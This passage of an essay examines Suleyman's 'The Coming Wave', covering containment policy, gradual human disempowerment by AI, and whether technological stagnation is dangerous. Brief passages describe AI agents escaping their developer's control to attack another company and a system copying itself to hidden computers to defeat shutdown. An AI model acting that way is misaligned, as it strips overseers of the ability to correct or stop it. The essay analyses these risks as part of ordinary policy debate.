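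Partial controls reduce the risk, but only very thorough ones reduce it by much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose there are a million such people, and the number needed to cause devastation is somewhere between one and a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of people removes only 0.3 of the six factors of ten in that range, so the risk falls by 0.3 / 6, or 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a control that denied 99.9 per cent of them the means would halve the risk.

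Supplier controls fail if the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are in Bostrom's example. Open-weight AI models are already almost that easy to get, and better benchtop DNA machines could make the ingredients for biology easier to get too. Criminals can also look for a country with laxer rules.

### Making attacks less effective

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which he first set out in 2002, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It can work even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because a vaccine that comes before an engineered virus is far more useful than one that comes after. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. Even a month's delay could matter if a dangerous technology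 posed a significant risk every month until a defence was ready.

In a 2023 essay on techno-optimism, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. This means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He prefers defences that don't require people to trust a central authority. His proposal is almost the opposite of the panopticon, because defences such as air filters work even if nobody knows who released a virus.

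Arithmetic from epidemiology shows how much such defences would have to achieve. If each infected person infects R others, an outbreak shrinks once protective measures prevent more than

1 − 1/R

of those infections. For R = 3, they must prevent more than two thirds, and for R = 10, more than nine tenths. Several partial measures can add up to this. If filters prevent half of all infections and masks prevent half of the rest, together they prevent three quarters.

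But filters protect people only once builders have installed them in enough schools, homes and offices. Defences spread slowly, while an attacker needs only one working weapon. Protective research is also hard to identify in advance. Cheaper ways to make vaccines may also make pathogens cheaper to produce, and a ban on risky work can hold back law-abiding researchers while a hostile government continues it. Bostrom adds that the approach can't solve a vulnerability if attack remains much easier than defence, as it may for nuclear weapons. Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone either. In a 2025 follow-up, he discussed having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

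### Slowing invention with ordinary institutions

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote AI Impacts' case studies of resisted technologies, disagrees with some writers on AI who have argued that a lasting ban on artificial general intelligence would need a worldwide police state. He suggests that someone who learned in 1978 that the United States would build almost no new nuclear power plants until 2023 might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government. In fact, ordinary regulation was enough to stop almost all construction, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

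Heninger argues that preventing innovation is easier than preventing copying. Innovators need skilled colleagues, investors, reliable laws and the prospect of profit, and these come together in only a few places. If regulation destroys such a cluster, the work usually doesn't move to another country. Copying is easier because the design already exists and everyone can see that it works. A government may therefore be able to stop an invention by imposing licences, liability and inspections on companies and laboratories, but to stop copying it might have to search people's homes and computers.

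This is a good answer to the claim that restraint always requires tyranny, but Heninger's examples mostly lasted about fifty years, and he accepts that they are much weaker evidence about a ban lasting a thousand. He doubts that a police state would survive that long either, because each new generation has to be persuaded to keep any institution. AI research is also easier to move than nuclear engineering, and China already has strong AI companies, so American regulation alone would leave China's AI cluster intact.

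His argument also offers little help with technologies that already exist, such as CRISPR and today's open-weight models. And it assumes that regulators know which field to restrict. A Type 1 discovery could come from harmless research, and a scientist might publish it before anyone noticed the danger.

### Suleyman's ten steps

Suleyman ends *The Coming Wave* with ten steps toward containment, and few of them involve watching individuals.

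| Step | What he proposes | Who comes under scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | An Apollo-style research programme; a reliable off switch | AI developers |
| Audits | Outside tests of AI systems; identity checks on customers; screening of all synthetic DNA | Developers and their customers |
| Choke points | Use the small number of chip and cloud companies to slow development | A few companies |
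| Makers | Developers build in controls, and critics help with the work | Developers |
| Businesses | Company structures that combine profit with a social purpose | Companies |
| Government | License advanced systems, record harms, tax automation and retrain workers | Licence holders, possibly including individuals |
| Alliances | Treaties and an international AI Audit Authority | States and large developers |
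| Culture | Share failures openly, as airlines do | Nobody |
| Movements | Public pressure for all of this | Nobody |
| Coherence | Make the other nine steps support each other | Nobody further |

Of Suleyman's ten steps, only audits clearly require checks on individuals, and those checks apply to people who buy powerful tools. Licensing could become intrusive if governments extended it to small users. The programme as a whole is far from a surveillance state, which is a problem for his argument. The steps would prevent a catastrophe only if a lone attacker can be stopped upstream or defended against, and in that case the choice between catastrophe and dystopia is less stark than he claims.

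Suleyman, in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, calls regulation essential but not enough by itself. He told the consultancy Roland Berger, in its *AI and society*, that containment will work only when everyone gets involved, and compared it to action on climate change, which became serious once ordinary people cared. The comparison suits some dangers better than others, because emissions fall if most people cooperate, but a single person who refuses could start a pandemic. Public pressure could still make governments regulate suppliers and pay for defences.

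Mitcham and Fuchs note that Suleyman spends three quarters of the book arguing that containment is not possible. That leaves him little space to show that the ten steps would overcome the obstacles he describes.

### Emergency powers

Controls introduced in an emergency can outlast it. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 because of the war and kept them until 1952. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and by the time it ended two years later, parliament had written several of the emergency powers into permanent law. Governments do give up some powers, and most ended their COVID-19 lockdowns. But lockdowns disrupted almost everyone's daily life, so voters had a strong reason to want them gone. People might hardly notice automated monitoring once they got used to it, and fewer would demand its removal.

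Bostrom replies that waiting for a disaster could lead to harsher measures. If nuclear bombs were easy to make and had destroyed a few great cities, he expects that the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might therefore reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a harsher system from being built in panic. He also points out that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. One option is to build the system early and leave it mostly unused.

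He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits it is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and showing each only the information it needs. This would help against one corrupt official, but much less against a government that controlled all the bodies. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term "response risk" for the danger that a response to a threat itself does harm. They warn that an authoritarian state could co-opt Bostrom's surveillance system, and they want the public to have a say in which risks are worth taking.

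Bostrom's reply is a strong argument for acting before a disaster, but not necessarily for universal monitoring. Governments could also use calm years to tighten checks on suppliers, improve ventilation and prepare vaccines. These measures would reduce the chance of a disaster that leads to a crackdown, and they would be much less useful to a future dictator than a network of cameras worn around everyone's necks.

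## Will humans stop being the main drivers of change on Earth?

Every control described so far, from an export licence to a camera worn around the neck, relies on people to use it. Suleyman doubts that this will last. In "Life After the Anthropocene", the short closing chapter of *The Coming Wave*, he warns that people may no longer be "the primary planetary drivers", according to the extracts on Principus. The Anthropocene is the period in which people have been the strongest influence on the planet, so the title implies that this period will end.

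Suleyman is less definite than his title, writing only that people "may" lose this role "ultimately". He is more pessimistic in an earlier chapter, where he writes that the wave, in its most dramatic forms, could mean humanity will "no longer be at the top of the food chain", according to akos.ma. Yet in the closing chapter he also asks that technology serve people "always on our terms", which would require people to still be in charge.

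The answer depends largely on what "driver" means. It could mean whatever moves the most matter and energy, or whoever decides what that activity is for. For example, an excavator moves far more earth than its operator could, but the operator decides where to dig.

Human bodies stopped being the main physical driver of change on Earth long ago. A body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people run on roughly 0.8 trillion watts. The fuels, reactors, dams and turbines behind the world economy supply about 20 trillion. Few people thought of this as losing control of the planet, because people still chose how to use that power.

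### The age of humans

Paul Crutzen, a chemist also involved in the geoengineering debate, and the biologist Eugene Stoermer popularised the word "Anthropocene" in 2000. They proposed that human activity had ended the Holocene, the mild period since the last ice age, and begun a new epoch.

In 2020 Emily Elhacham and colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute estimated that the things people have made, mostly concrete, gravel, bricks, asphalt and metal, now weighed as much as all life on Earth, about 1.1 trillion tonnes. In 1900 they weighed about 3 per cent as much. The crossover date is uncertain by about six years, and it moves into the 2030s if the water in living things is counted. Among mammals, livestock make up about 60 per cent of the total weight, people 36 per cent and wild species only 4 per cent. But weight reflects past activity more than power to drive change, because materials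 such as concrete do little once they are in place.

Geologists refused to make the Anthropocene a formal epoch. The proposal would have started it in 1952, when plutonium from hydrogen bomb tests began settling in the mud of a Canadian lake. According to *Anthropocene Boundaries and Planetary Political Thinking*, twelve of the 22 members of the responsible subcommission voted against it in March 2024, amid complaints about procedure and a challenge to the vote's validity. The International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result and expected people to keep using the word informally. Many opponents thought that human influence began thousands of years earlier, with farming, and at different times in different places. They were rejecting a date and a label, so the vote is not evidence that human influence is small.

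*How to Live at the End of the World* notes that the Anthropocene story describes human beings as "a collective force". Nobody directs this force, and no parliament voted to warm the planet. Governments that want to stop the warming find it hard. Suleyman's claim therefore starts from a world that people shape through billions of separate choices, often with results that none of them wanted. Since nobody is in overall control now, a future lack of control wouldn't be enough to show that machines had taken over.

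### Lovelock's electronic life

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that living things help to keep the Earth habitable (the Gaia hypothesis), argued in *Novacene* (2019) that AI will succeed humans as the main driver of change on Earth. According to Penguin Random House's summary of the book, the Anthropocene is ending after 300 years, and new beings will emerge from today's AI that think 10,000 times faster than we do. At that speed, they would do a year of human thinking in under an hour. Lovelock expected them to regard people roughly as people regard plants.

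He was cheerful about it. The sun is slowly getting brighter, and electronic beings would need a cool planet too. Living things help to cool the Earth, so he thought these beings would have good reason to keep them alive.

This is a weak guarantee for people. The sun brightens by only about 1 per cent in 100 million years, which gives a fast-thinking machine no reason to protect anyone this century. The cooling also depends much more on plants, plankton and microbes than on humans.

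Lovelock also doesn't explain how fast thought would give machines power. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster still has to wait for a factory to be built or a cell to divide, and today's AI depends on people for its chips and electricity. Lovelock may be right that machines will out-think us, but to become the main drivers of change they would also have to gain control of power stations, mines and weapons, or get people to do as they say.

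### Haff's technosphere

The American geologist Peter Haff thought that people had already lost much of their control, without any new kind of mind. In papers published from 2014, he described a "technosphere" made up of the world's large technological systems, such as power grids, transport networks and cities, along with the organisations that run them and people themselves. Most people can't noticeably influence these systems, but they have to do work that keeps them going because they depend on the systems for food, heat and income.

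Haff's account explains why people feel powerless before systems that other people built, but it doesn't show that humanity as a whole is powerless. A government can redesign a road network even though a single commuter can't. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments acting together phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Suleyman himself lists that treaty among the rare "glimmers of containment". Haff's idea is also hard to test, because if every human decision counts as the behaviour of one of the technosphere's parts, no observation could show that people were in charge.

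One of Haff's rules is that the technosphere has to provide most people with conditions in which they can survive and work, because it would stop without them. People would lose that protection if machines could do the work instead.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues build their argument on that possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott. The larger reason, in their view, is that these systems have always needed people to function, and so have had to keep them alive, educated and fairly cooperative. AI could gradually remove this dependence, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

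The process would begin with ordinary competition. American workers have received around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output, so what workers buy influences what companies make. If AI does a job better or more cheaply, companies that keep people in the job, or insist on having people check every decision, may lose to companies that don't. Once a skill looks likely to be automated, fewer people train for it, which makes the next replacement easier. Taxes add to the pressure to automate. According to Principus, Suleyman puts the average American tax rate at 25 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on equipment and software.

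States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers know that police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that check. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states" as a preview, because these states get their income from oil or similar sources and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have needed people to hold them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can produce ideas and pass them to each other, a harmful belief could spread even while it destroyed its human followers.

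Remedies in one area can create dependence in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend for their living on a state that no longer needs their work. Suleyman wants to shift taxes from labour to capital and suggests paying the public a dividend from company profits or value. His plan would give people an income, but by the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues, it could leave them with less power over their government.

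Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

A made-up example shows how hard the relative form would be to notice. Suppose AI-directed activity starts at 1 per cent of the economy and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the part that people direct grows by 3 per cent. After 30 years, people have 2.4 times their original income but direct only half of the economy. After 50 years, they have 4.4 times their original income and direct less than 5 per cent. Nobody's income ever falls. Rising wages might be misleading too. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages first rise, then collapse before machines can do every task.

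If ownership were widely spread, people could stay in control as owners even if labour's share of income fell to zero. A family that lives on its shares does no work for the companies it owns, yet it can still vote out the board. However, property rights depend on courts and police, so shares may be worth little under a government that no longer needs anyone's consent. Norway is a counterexample to the argument from oil states. It discovered large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. But it still needed its citizens' work and taxes, so it never had the complete independence from people that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

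### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in such scenarios hardly fight back. He sees technological determinism in both Kulveit's account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In his view, both describe how each harm makes the next one worse but leave out the protests, laws and conflicts that would slow the process.

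Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could cause upheaval before AI could take it. He calls this a "social singularity". It could lead to restrictions, but also to political violence or a faster arms race, so he predicts that history will branch rather than move smoothly towards human irrelevance.

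He is right that an unopposed slide is unlikely. New York's moratorium on large data centres shows that some resistance has already become law. But he is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider that people might use the state and public opinion to defend their position. They reply that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence both.

The disagreement is mainly about timing. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and a protest works best while the police might refuse orders. People who resist early still have most of their power, but if they wait until machines have replaced them in most jobs, they may be angrier and have less to bargain with. In my toy example, incomes keep rising, so people might not feel the need to resist until it was late. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but no reason to expect humans to win.

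### Organisms that nobody directs

Synthetic biology is a separate way humans could stop being the main drivers of change, because a living thing can physically transform a planet without deciding anything. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes that released oxygen as waste began to change the atmosphere.

People have already released organisms they couldn't recall. In 1935 Australian officials brought in about a hundred cane toads to eat beetles in the sugar fields. The toads failed to control the beetles, and Australia now probably has more than 200 million toads. An engineered organism could spread further if its designers gave it an advantage over its wild relatives, or a gene drive to spread the change. *(Human-Inflected) Evolution in an Age of (Human-Induced) Extinction* discusses conservation that would intervene "into evolution itself", since saving an endangered species may require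 changing its genes. After the release, natural selection would act on the altered population, and the designers would no longer control how it changed.

Most engineered microbes are unlikely to replace humans as the main drivers of change on Earth. Their added genes usually drain their energy, so wild competitors outgrow them outside the laboratory. A mirror bacterium might be an exception, but nobody has made one.

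Even a disastrous organism would replace humans as the main driver of change only on the physical reading. People could lose control of an ecosystem, and with it much of what happens on the planet, without anything else gaining control. That would differ from the handover to AI that Suleyman's claim easily brings to mind. People also can't bargain with a microbe or switch it off, so the decision that matters is whether to release it.

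### Who uses the power, and who decides?

Electricity use gives a rough test of the physical claim about AI. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or around 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity consumption. Electricity makes up about a fifth of the energy that homes, vehicles and businesses use, so data centres account for less than 0.5 per cent of that energy. Much of their work, such as storing files, streaming films and processing payments, involves no AI.

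On this measure, AI is far from being the main driver of change on Earth. If data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent a year and total use by 3 per cent, data centres would take about 27 years to reach half of the total, and builders would probably run short of sites and grid connections before then. Data centres already have a larger effect in some places, such as Ireland, where they used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024.

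We can't tell from electricity use who makes the decisions, however. A program that chooses which companies get loans may use less power than one that streams football. Adoption surveys don't settle this either, because they count the firms that use AI, not the decisions those firms have handed over to it. Expert opinion is a little more relevant. *Being Human in 2035* (2025), from Imagining the Digital Future, canvassed a selected group of technology experts, 301 of whom answered at least one question. A majority expected AI to bring "deep and meaningful" or even "dramatic" changes in people's abilities and behaviour by 2035. But those changes could happen even if people still made every important decision.

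Better evidence comes from cases where software has already acted on its own. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, before they recovered almost as fast. No person could have followed the trades as they happened, but people could still undo some of the results and change the rules afterwards. Exchanges cancelled thousands of the worst trades, and regulators introduced automatic halts for shares that move too sharply.

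Australia's Robodebt scheme is a less comforting example. From 2015 the government used software to compare the earnings welfare recipients had reported with an average of their yearly income, and demanded repayment where the two didn't match. The averaging was unlawful, and the scheme wrongly claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people. A legal challenge and public anger ended it after about four years, and in 2023 a royal commission blamed ministers and officials. The software had made the individual decisions using a method that politicians chose and defended, but their role made little practical difference to the people who received the bills.

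Neither case involved modern AI, and both ended with people in charge. More recently, OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time when they attacked Hugging Face, but Anthropic was able to switch off Claude Fable 5 for every customer after the US government's order. I know of no case in which an AI system has permanently taken an important decision away from people determined to keep it.

### Acting alone for human ends

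A system can carry out a task without human direction and still serve a purpose that people chose. A thermostat turns on the heating while its owner is asleep, and an autopilot makes thousands of corrections without the pilot ordering them. In both cases somebody has chosen the goal, can see roughly whether the system is meeting it, and can turn the system off.

People can stay in control of a technology even when its inventor doesn't. Rowe (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, reprints Suleyman's remark that the makers of the atomic bomb could no more prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford could prevent a car accident. Suleyman is describing makers who lose control to other people, such as the drivers of Ford's cars. This has happened with many inventions and is much less alarming than all of us losing control to a machine.

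In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman called for AI that would leave people in charge. It would far exceed human ability in areas such as medicine and energy but always serve people. He wanted it to have firm limits and little autonomy, and he preferred systems built for particular problems to one that could do anything. This is close to the phrase "always on our terms" in the book's last chapter, and it suggests that he wants to prevent humanity from losing its leading role.

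Designing AI to be obedient addresses Lovelock's scenario better than Kulveit's. An obedient system won't set itself up as a rival to humanity, but it can still replace a clerk, a soldier or a taxpayer, so gradual disempowerment can happen without any disobedience. Although Microsoft can decide how its own AI behaves, it can't decide how many people other companies will continue to employ.

### How would anyone know?

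Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. These are useful warning signs, but any of them could rise while people are still in control. The table lists other signs to look for.

| Warning sign | How people could still be in control | What would suggest that they weren't |
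|---|---|---|
| AI makes most of a company's major decisions | The owners set its goals and can replace it | The owners want a different policy and can't get it carried out |
| Workers' share of income falls towards zero | People live on shares, pensions or a public dividend | Households command less and less while output grows |
| AI produces most popular films, news and books | People choose them and can go elsewhere | People who want to avoid AI can't take part in public life |
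| Taxes on AI companies fund the state | Voters can still remove a government and change its policies | Governments change but policies don't, or rulers abolish elections at no cost to themselves |

The clearest sign that humans had lost control of an AI system would be if the people with legal authority over it agreed that they wanted to stop or redirect it, tried seriously, and failed repeatedly. Their agreement is essential because people can also fail when their aims conflict. Governments fail to cut emissions largely because they and their voters want different things, so that failure doesn't show that humans have lost control of power stations.

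An attempt to shut down an AI system could fail for technical reasons, such as the system having copied itself to computers that nobody could find. It could also fail because people had come to depend on the system. A government with a working off switch might be unable to use it if nobody left in the tax office knew how to collect taxes by hand. This kind of dependence can grow for years before an emergency exposes it. Some hospitals test their generators by deliberately cutting off mains power, and a government could test its dependence on AI by running a port or a benefits office without it for a day.

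## Would stagnation be dangerous, and how likely is it?

People who fear losing control of AI could refuse to build better AI, and a very cautious society might refuse new technology in general. Suleyman and Bhaskar think that would be dangerous too, because "technologically stagnant societies are historically unstable and prone to collapse" and eventually lose the capacity to solve problems. They give no example when they make this claim in their first chapter, but it matters to their argument because a society that could safely stagnate could escape their dilemma by giving up dangerous technology.

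### Slower growth, a long standstill and a permanent one

Rich countries have already had decades of slower growth. Brunel University's *The great acceleration* dates the fastest growth to 1950–73 and discusses the geographer Danny Dorling, who expects the slowdown to produce a new social order with less consumerism. But incomes still grow when growth is slow, doubling in 35 years at 2 per cent a year and in 70 years at 1 per cent.

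A stagnation lasting centuries would be far more serious. Invention would almost stop, although people could keep sharing existing technology, and progress might later resume.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. He defines it as a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the maximum possible productivity and control over nature. This could happen through a collapse with no recovery, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, or a plateau.

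Bostrom thinks a permanent collapse, a cycle of collapse and recovery, and a lasting plateau would each need a special explanation. Survivors of a nuclear war would probably rebuild. A cycle would need a cause strong enough to destroy civilisation every time but never strong enough to kill everyone. A plateau might need a stable world regime that blocked new technology. He also argues that the longer the period considered, the less likely humanity is to stay near its present level, because it would eventually advance or fall into ruin.

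Growth can't continue at today's rates for ever. An economy that expanded by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would grow by a factor of about 10^86, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Bostrom worries that progress might stop far below what is possible.

### Is permanent stagnation as bad as extinction?

Bostrom groups extinction and permanent stagnation together because either would destroy most of the future's potential value. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person would have existed anyway. If Earth supported a billion people for another billion years, there would be about 10^16 lives of normal length. If our descendants settled much of the universe and ran minds on computers, he estimates there would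 be at least 10^52.

Stagnation is comparable to extinction only under the larger estimate of future lives. If people stopped inventing things but survived on Earth for a billion years, all 10^16 lives in the smaller estimate could still be lived. The loss from stagnation therefore consists almost entirely of space settlers and digital minds, which might never be possible.

Many people also deny that failing to create those lives would be a loss. They may think we owe nothing to people who will never exist, though we owe a great deal to those who will. On this view, extinction would still be terrible if it killed eight billion people, but a peaceful plateau might harm nobody. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that longtermists, who make the far future a moral priority, would have to treat even an ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years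 as a catastrophe on a par with nuclear war. The implication may be even odder, since by Bostrom's reasoning a permanent plateau would be much worse than a nuclear war from which humanity recovered.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, defends the value of future lives in a 2022 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child who would know only extreme suffering. If a terrible life counts against creating someone, he asks, why doesn't a wonderful life count in favour? One answer is that a suffering child can complain, but nobody exists to complain about missing a wonderful life. Philosophers still disagree, and MacAskill calls the subject one of the hardest in moral philosophy.

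Bostrom gives other reasons to avoid existential catastrophes, such as loyalty to projects passed down for generations. These reasons count strongly against extinction but less against a plateau. In a plateau, scientists would lose much of their project, but people could still write music, raise children and make their societies fairer.

Even if Bostrom is right about permanent stagnation, his argument doesn't extend to a pause of two hundred years. He cares about where humanity ends up, and he calls a delay of several million years "brief" in this context. Anyone who uses his classification to argue against a pause has to show that the pause would become permanent or cause some other disaster.

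### The harms of standing still

Some problems get worse unless people keep finding new answers. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, for example, so infections would become harder to treat if nobody developed new drugs. Resistance directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Limiting climate change depends only partly on new technology. In 2023 the International Energy Agency estimated that technologies not yet on the market would have to supply about 35 per cent of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050. A society that stopped inventing could still build solar panels and reactors, but the remaining cuts would be harder to make.

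The New Republic uses resource limits to argue against growth. It cites the geologist Simon Michaux, who estimates that replacing fossil fuels would require 940 million tonnes of nickel, which would take 400 years to mine at today's capacity. But many new electric cars use batteries without nickel. Such limits depend heavily on the technology people have, so they would constrain a society most if it stopped inventing.

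A second danger is what MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), calls an unsustainable state. People may already be able to destroy civilisation but not yet able to protect it. If progress stopped then, they would face the same danger every year until something went wrong. Aschenbrenner, in *The Risks of Stagnation*, describes the same problem and concludes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years.

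But the risk need not stay constant. A society can become safer without inventing anything, by dismantling warheads, stockpiling masks or installing existing air filters in more buildings. Stagnation would also prevent the invention of new weapons. It becomes the trap MacAskill describes only if it begins after the dangerous technologies are invented but before the defences against them are, and politics doesn't improve in the meantime.

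Stagnation might make politics worse. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people compare their lives with their own past and with the lives of others. When most people are better off than they used to be, they worry less about whether a neighbour is doing better still, and become more tolerant and more willing to share. When incomes stop growing, one person can gain only if another loses. Friedman acknowledged that the Great Depression was a large exception, because it led Americans to elect a government that expanded help for the poor.

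Survey evidence gives his theory some support. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed 20,400 Americans about zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group's gains come at another's expense. People whose families had become better off over the generations were less likely to think this way. But zero-sum thinkers supported both tighter immigration rules and more redistribution, so their views didn't fit neatly on the left or the right. The survey also compared families within a country that kept growing, so it can't show what would happen if a whole economy stopped growing. Japan has remained a stable democracy even though its income per person has grown by less than 1 per cent a year on average since the early 1990s.

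The last harm is that people would miss the benefits of further progress. Worldwide life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 in 2023, and a similar standstill in 1900 would have shortened billions of lives by decades. However, many people die early today because they can't get medicines that already exist. Spreading those medicines would save lives even if nobody invented another one, so the harm from stagnation would depend partly on whether it stopped the spread of existing technology as well as invention.

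### Do stagnant societies collapse?

Nearly every society before about 1800 was stagnant by modern standards. Technological progress was slow in most of the societies that collapsed and in most of those that lasted, so history gives very little basis for comparing stagnant societies with others.

Japan grew slowly under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 until 1868, mostly in peace, and restricted foreign trade and travel. The population grew during the first century or so and then stayed at a little over 30 million. Farming, crafts and schooling improved gradually, but the country suffered several severe famines. American warships arrived in 1853 and exposed Japan's military weakness, and the government fell fifteen years later. This suggests that a stagnant society is in danger when its rivals keep advancing. If the whole world stagnated, that particular danger would disappear.

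Inventive societies have fallen too. China under the Song dynasty had printed books, gunpowder weapons and magnetic compasses, but the Mongols finished conquering it in 1279.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) produced the most directly relevant study of how long states last, but it doesn't measure technology. They analysed the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states, using methods from medical research on survival. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Since technology advanced slowly for young and old states alike, slow progress can't by itself explain why the older ones were more fragile. Unsolved problems might have piled up over time, which would fit Suleyman's claim, but Scheffer and colleagues also suggest growing inequality, damaged land and rulers who took too much as possible causes. The end of a state in their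 data also didn't always mean that its society collapsed, since it might have been a conquest that most farmers survived.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter offers a better explanation of how stagnation might cause collapse. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, roads and laws, which all cost money. They try the easiest solutions first, so each addition brings less benefit than the last. Eventually people pay so much to maintain the system that they would be better off letting it break down, and an ordinary shock, such as an invasion or a bad harvest, is enough to make it collapse.

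New technology or a new source of energy can postpone this, so Tainter's theory partly supports Suleyman. But the underlying cause in the theory is costly complexity, and a society could reduce its costs without inventing anything. Tainter also thought that research has diminishing returns, in which case more innovation could not postpone the problem forever.

Scholars have proposed numerous explanations of collapse, as Roman notes in *Theories and Models*, but have not settled on one cause. Peter Turchin, who looks for mathematical patterns in history, says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 190* that past societies almost inevitably went through periods of political disintegration, but these did not always end in collapse. According to *The people's history of collapse*, Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, emphasises inequality and asks who suffers when a state falls, because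 most historical states were horrible to live in.

Collapse can also cause stagnation rather than result from it. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries. A historian who saw only the lack of progress afterwards might mistake it for the cause of the collapse.

The Soviet Union is probably the best modern example for Suleyman. Its growth slowed sharply from the 1970s, and the state broke up in 1991. Stagnation certainly weakened it, but so did nationalism, low oil prices and reforms the government couldn't control. North Korea's economy did far worse in the 1990s, but its government survived. The Soviet case is also a reason for caution about Kemp's question. Life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, so the end of an oppressive state can be deadly for ordinary people.

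Comparisons with ancient states may also understate how bad a collapse would be today. Resilience's *History suggests inequality ends in catastrophe we need another path* (2026) points out that earlier collapses affected limited areas. People could return to farming or hunting, and distant societies carried on. Today few city dwellers could feed themselves, and a breakdown might spread throughout the world economy. These differences would make a collapse more serious, but they don't make stagnation more likely to cause one.

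History therefore doesn't establish that stagnant societies are especially prone to collapse. Suleyman's case would be stronger if he relied on specific problems that modern societies can't yet solve, such as drug resistance, rather than on ancient history.

### Why growth might slow

Economists often describe growth from new ideas as the product of two quantities:

growth = research productivity × research effort.

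Effort is roughly the number of researchers, and productivity is how much growth each of them produces. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured both. They found that across the American economy, effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or just over 5 per cent a year. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

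If productivity falls by 5 per cent a year, then after t years it is 0.95^t of what it was. To keep growth constant, effort must double whenever productivity halves, which takes

t = log 2 / −log 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years.

So a country would need twice as many researchers about every 14 years just to grow at the same rate.

These figures may exaggerate the decline. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and a 1 per cent improvement in an advanced technology can be much larger in absolute terms than a 1 per cent improvement in a primitive one. Doubling the transistors on a chip once added a few thousand and now adds billions. Official statistics also miss much of the value of free services such as search engines. American growth depends partly on foreign research too, so it is hard to match the country's research effort with its results.

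Harder research would slow growth without necessarily ending it. Suppose growth starts at 2 per cent, and that productivity falls because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. If it falls by 5 per cent a year at first and effort then stays constant, a standard model puts growth after t years at

2 per cent / (1 + 0.05t).

Growth would fall to 1 per cent after 20 years and 0.33 per cent after a century. Incomes would still double during that century and keep rising afterwards, though ever more slowly.

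### Fewer people, fewer researchers

A shrinking population is more threatening, because research effort would fall as well. More than half of all countries already have too few births to keep their populations steady without immigration, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. A 2022 paper by Jones showed that if the population keeps shrinking, living standards could stop rising while the number of people falls towards zero.

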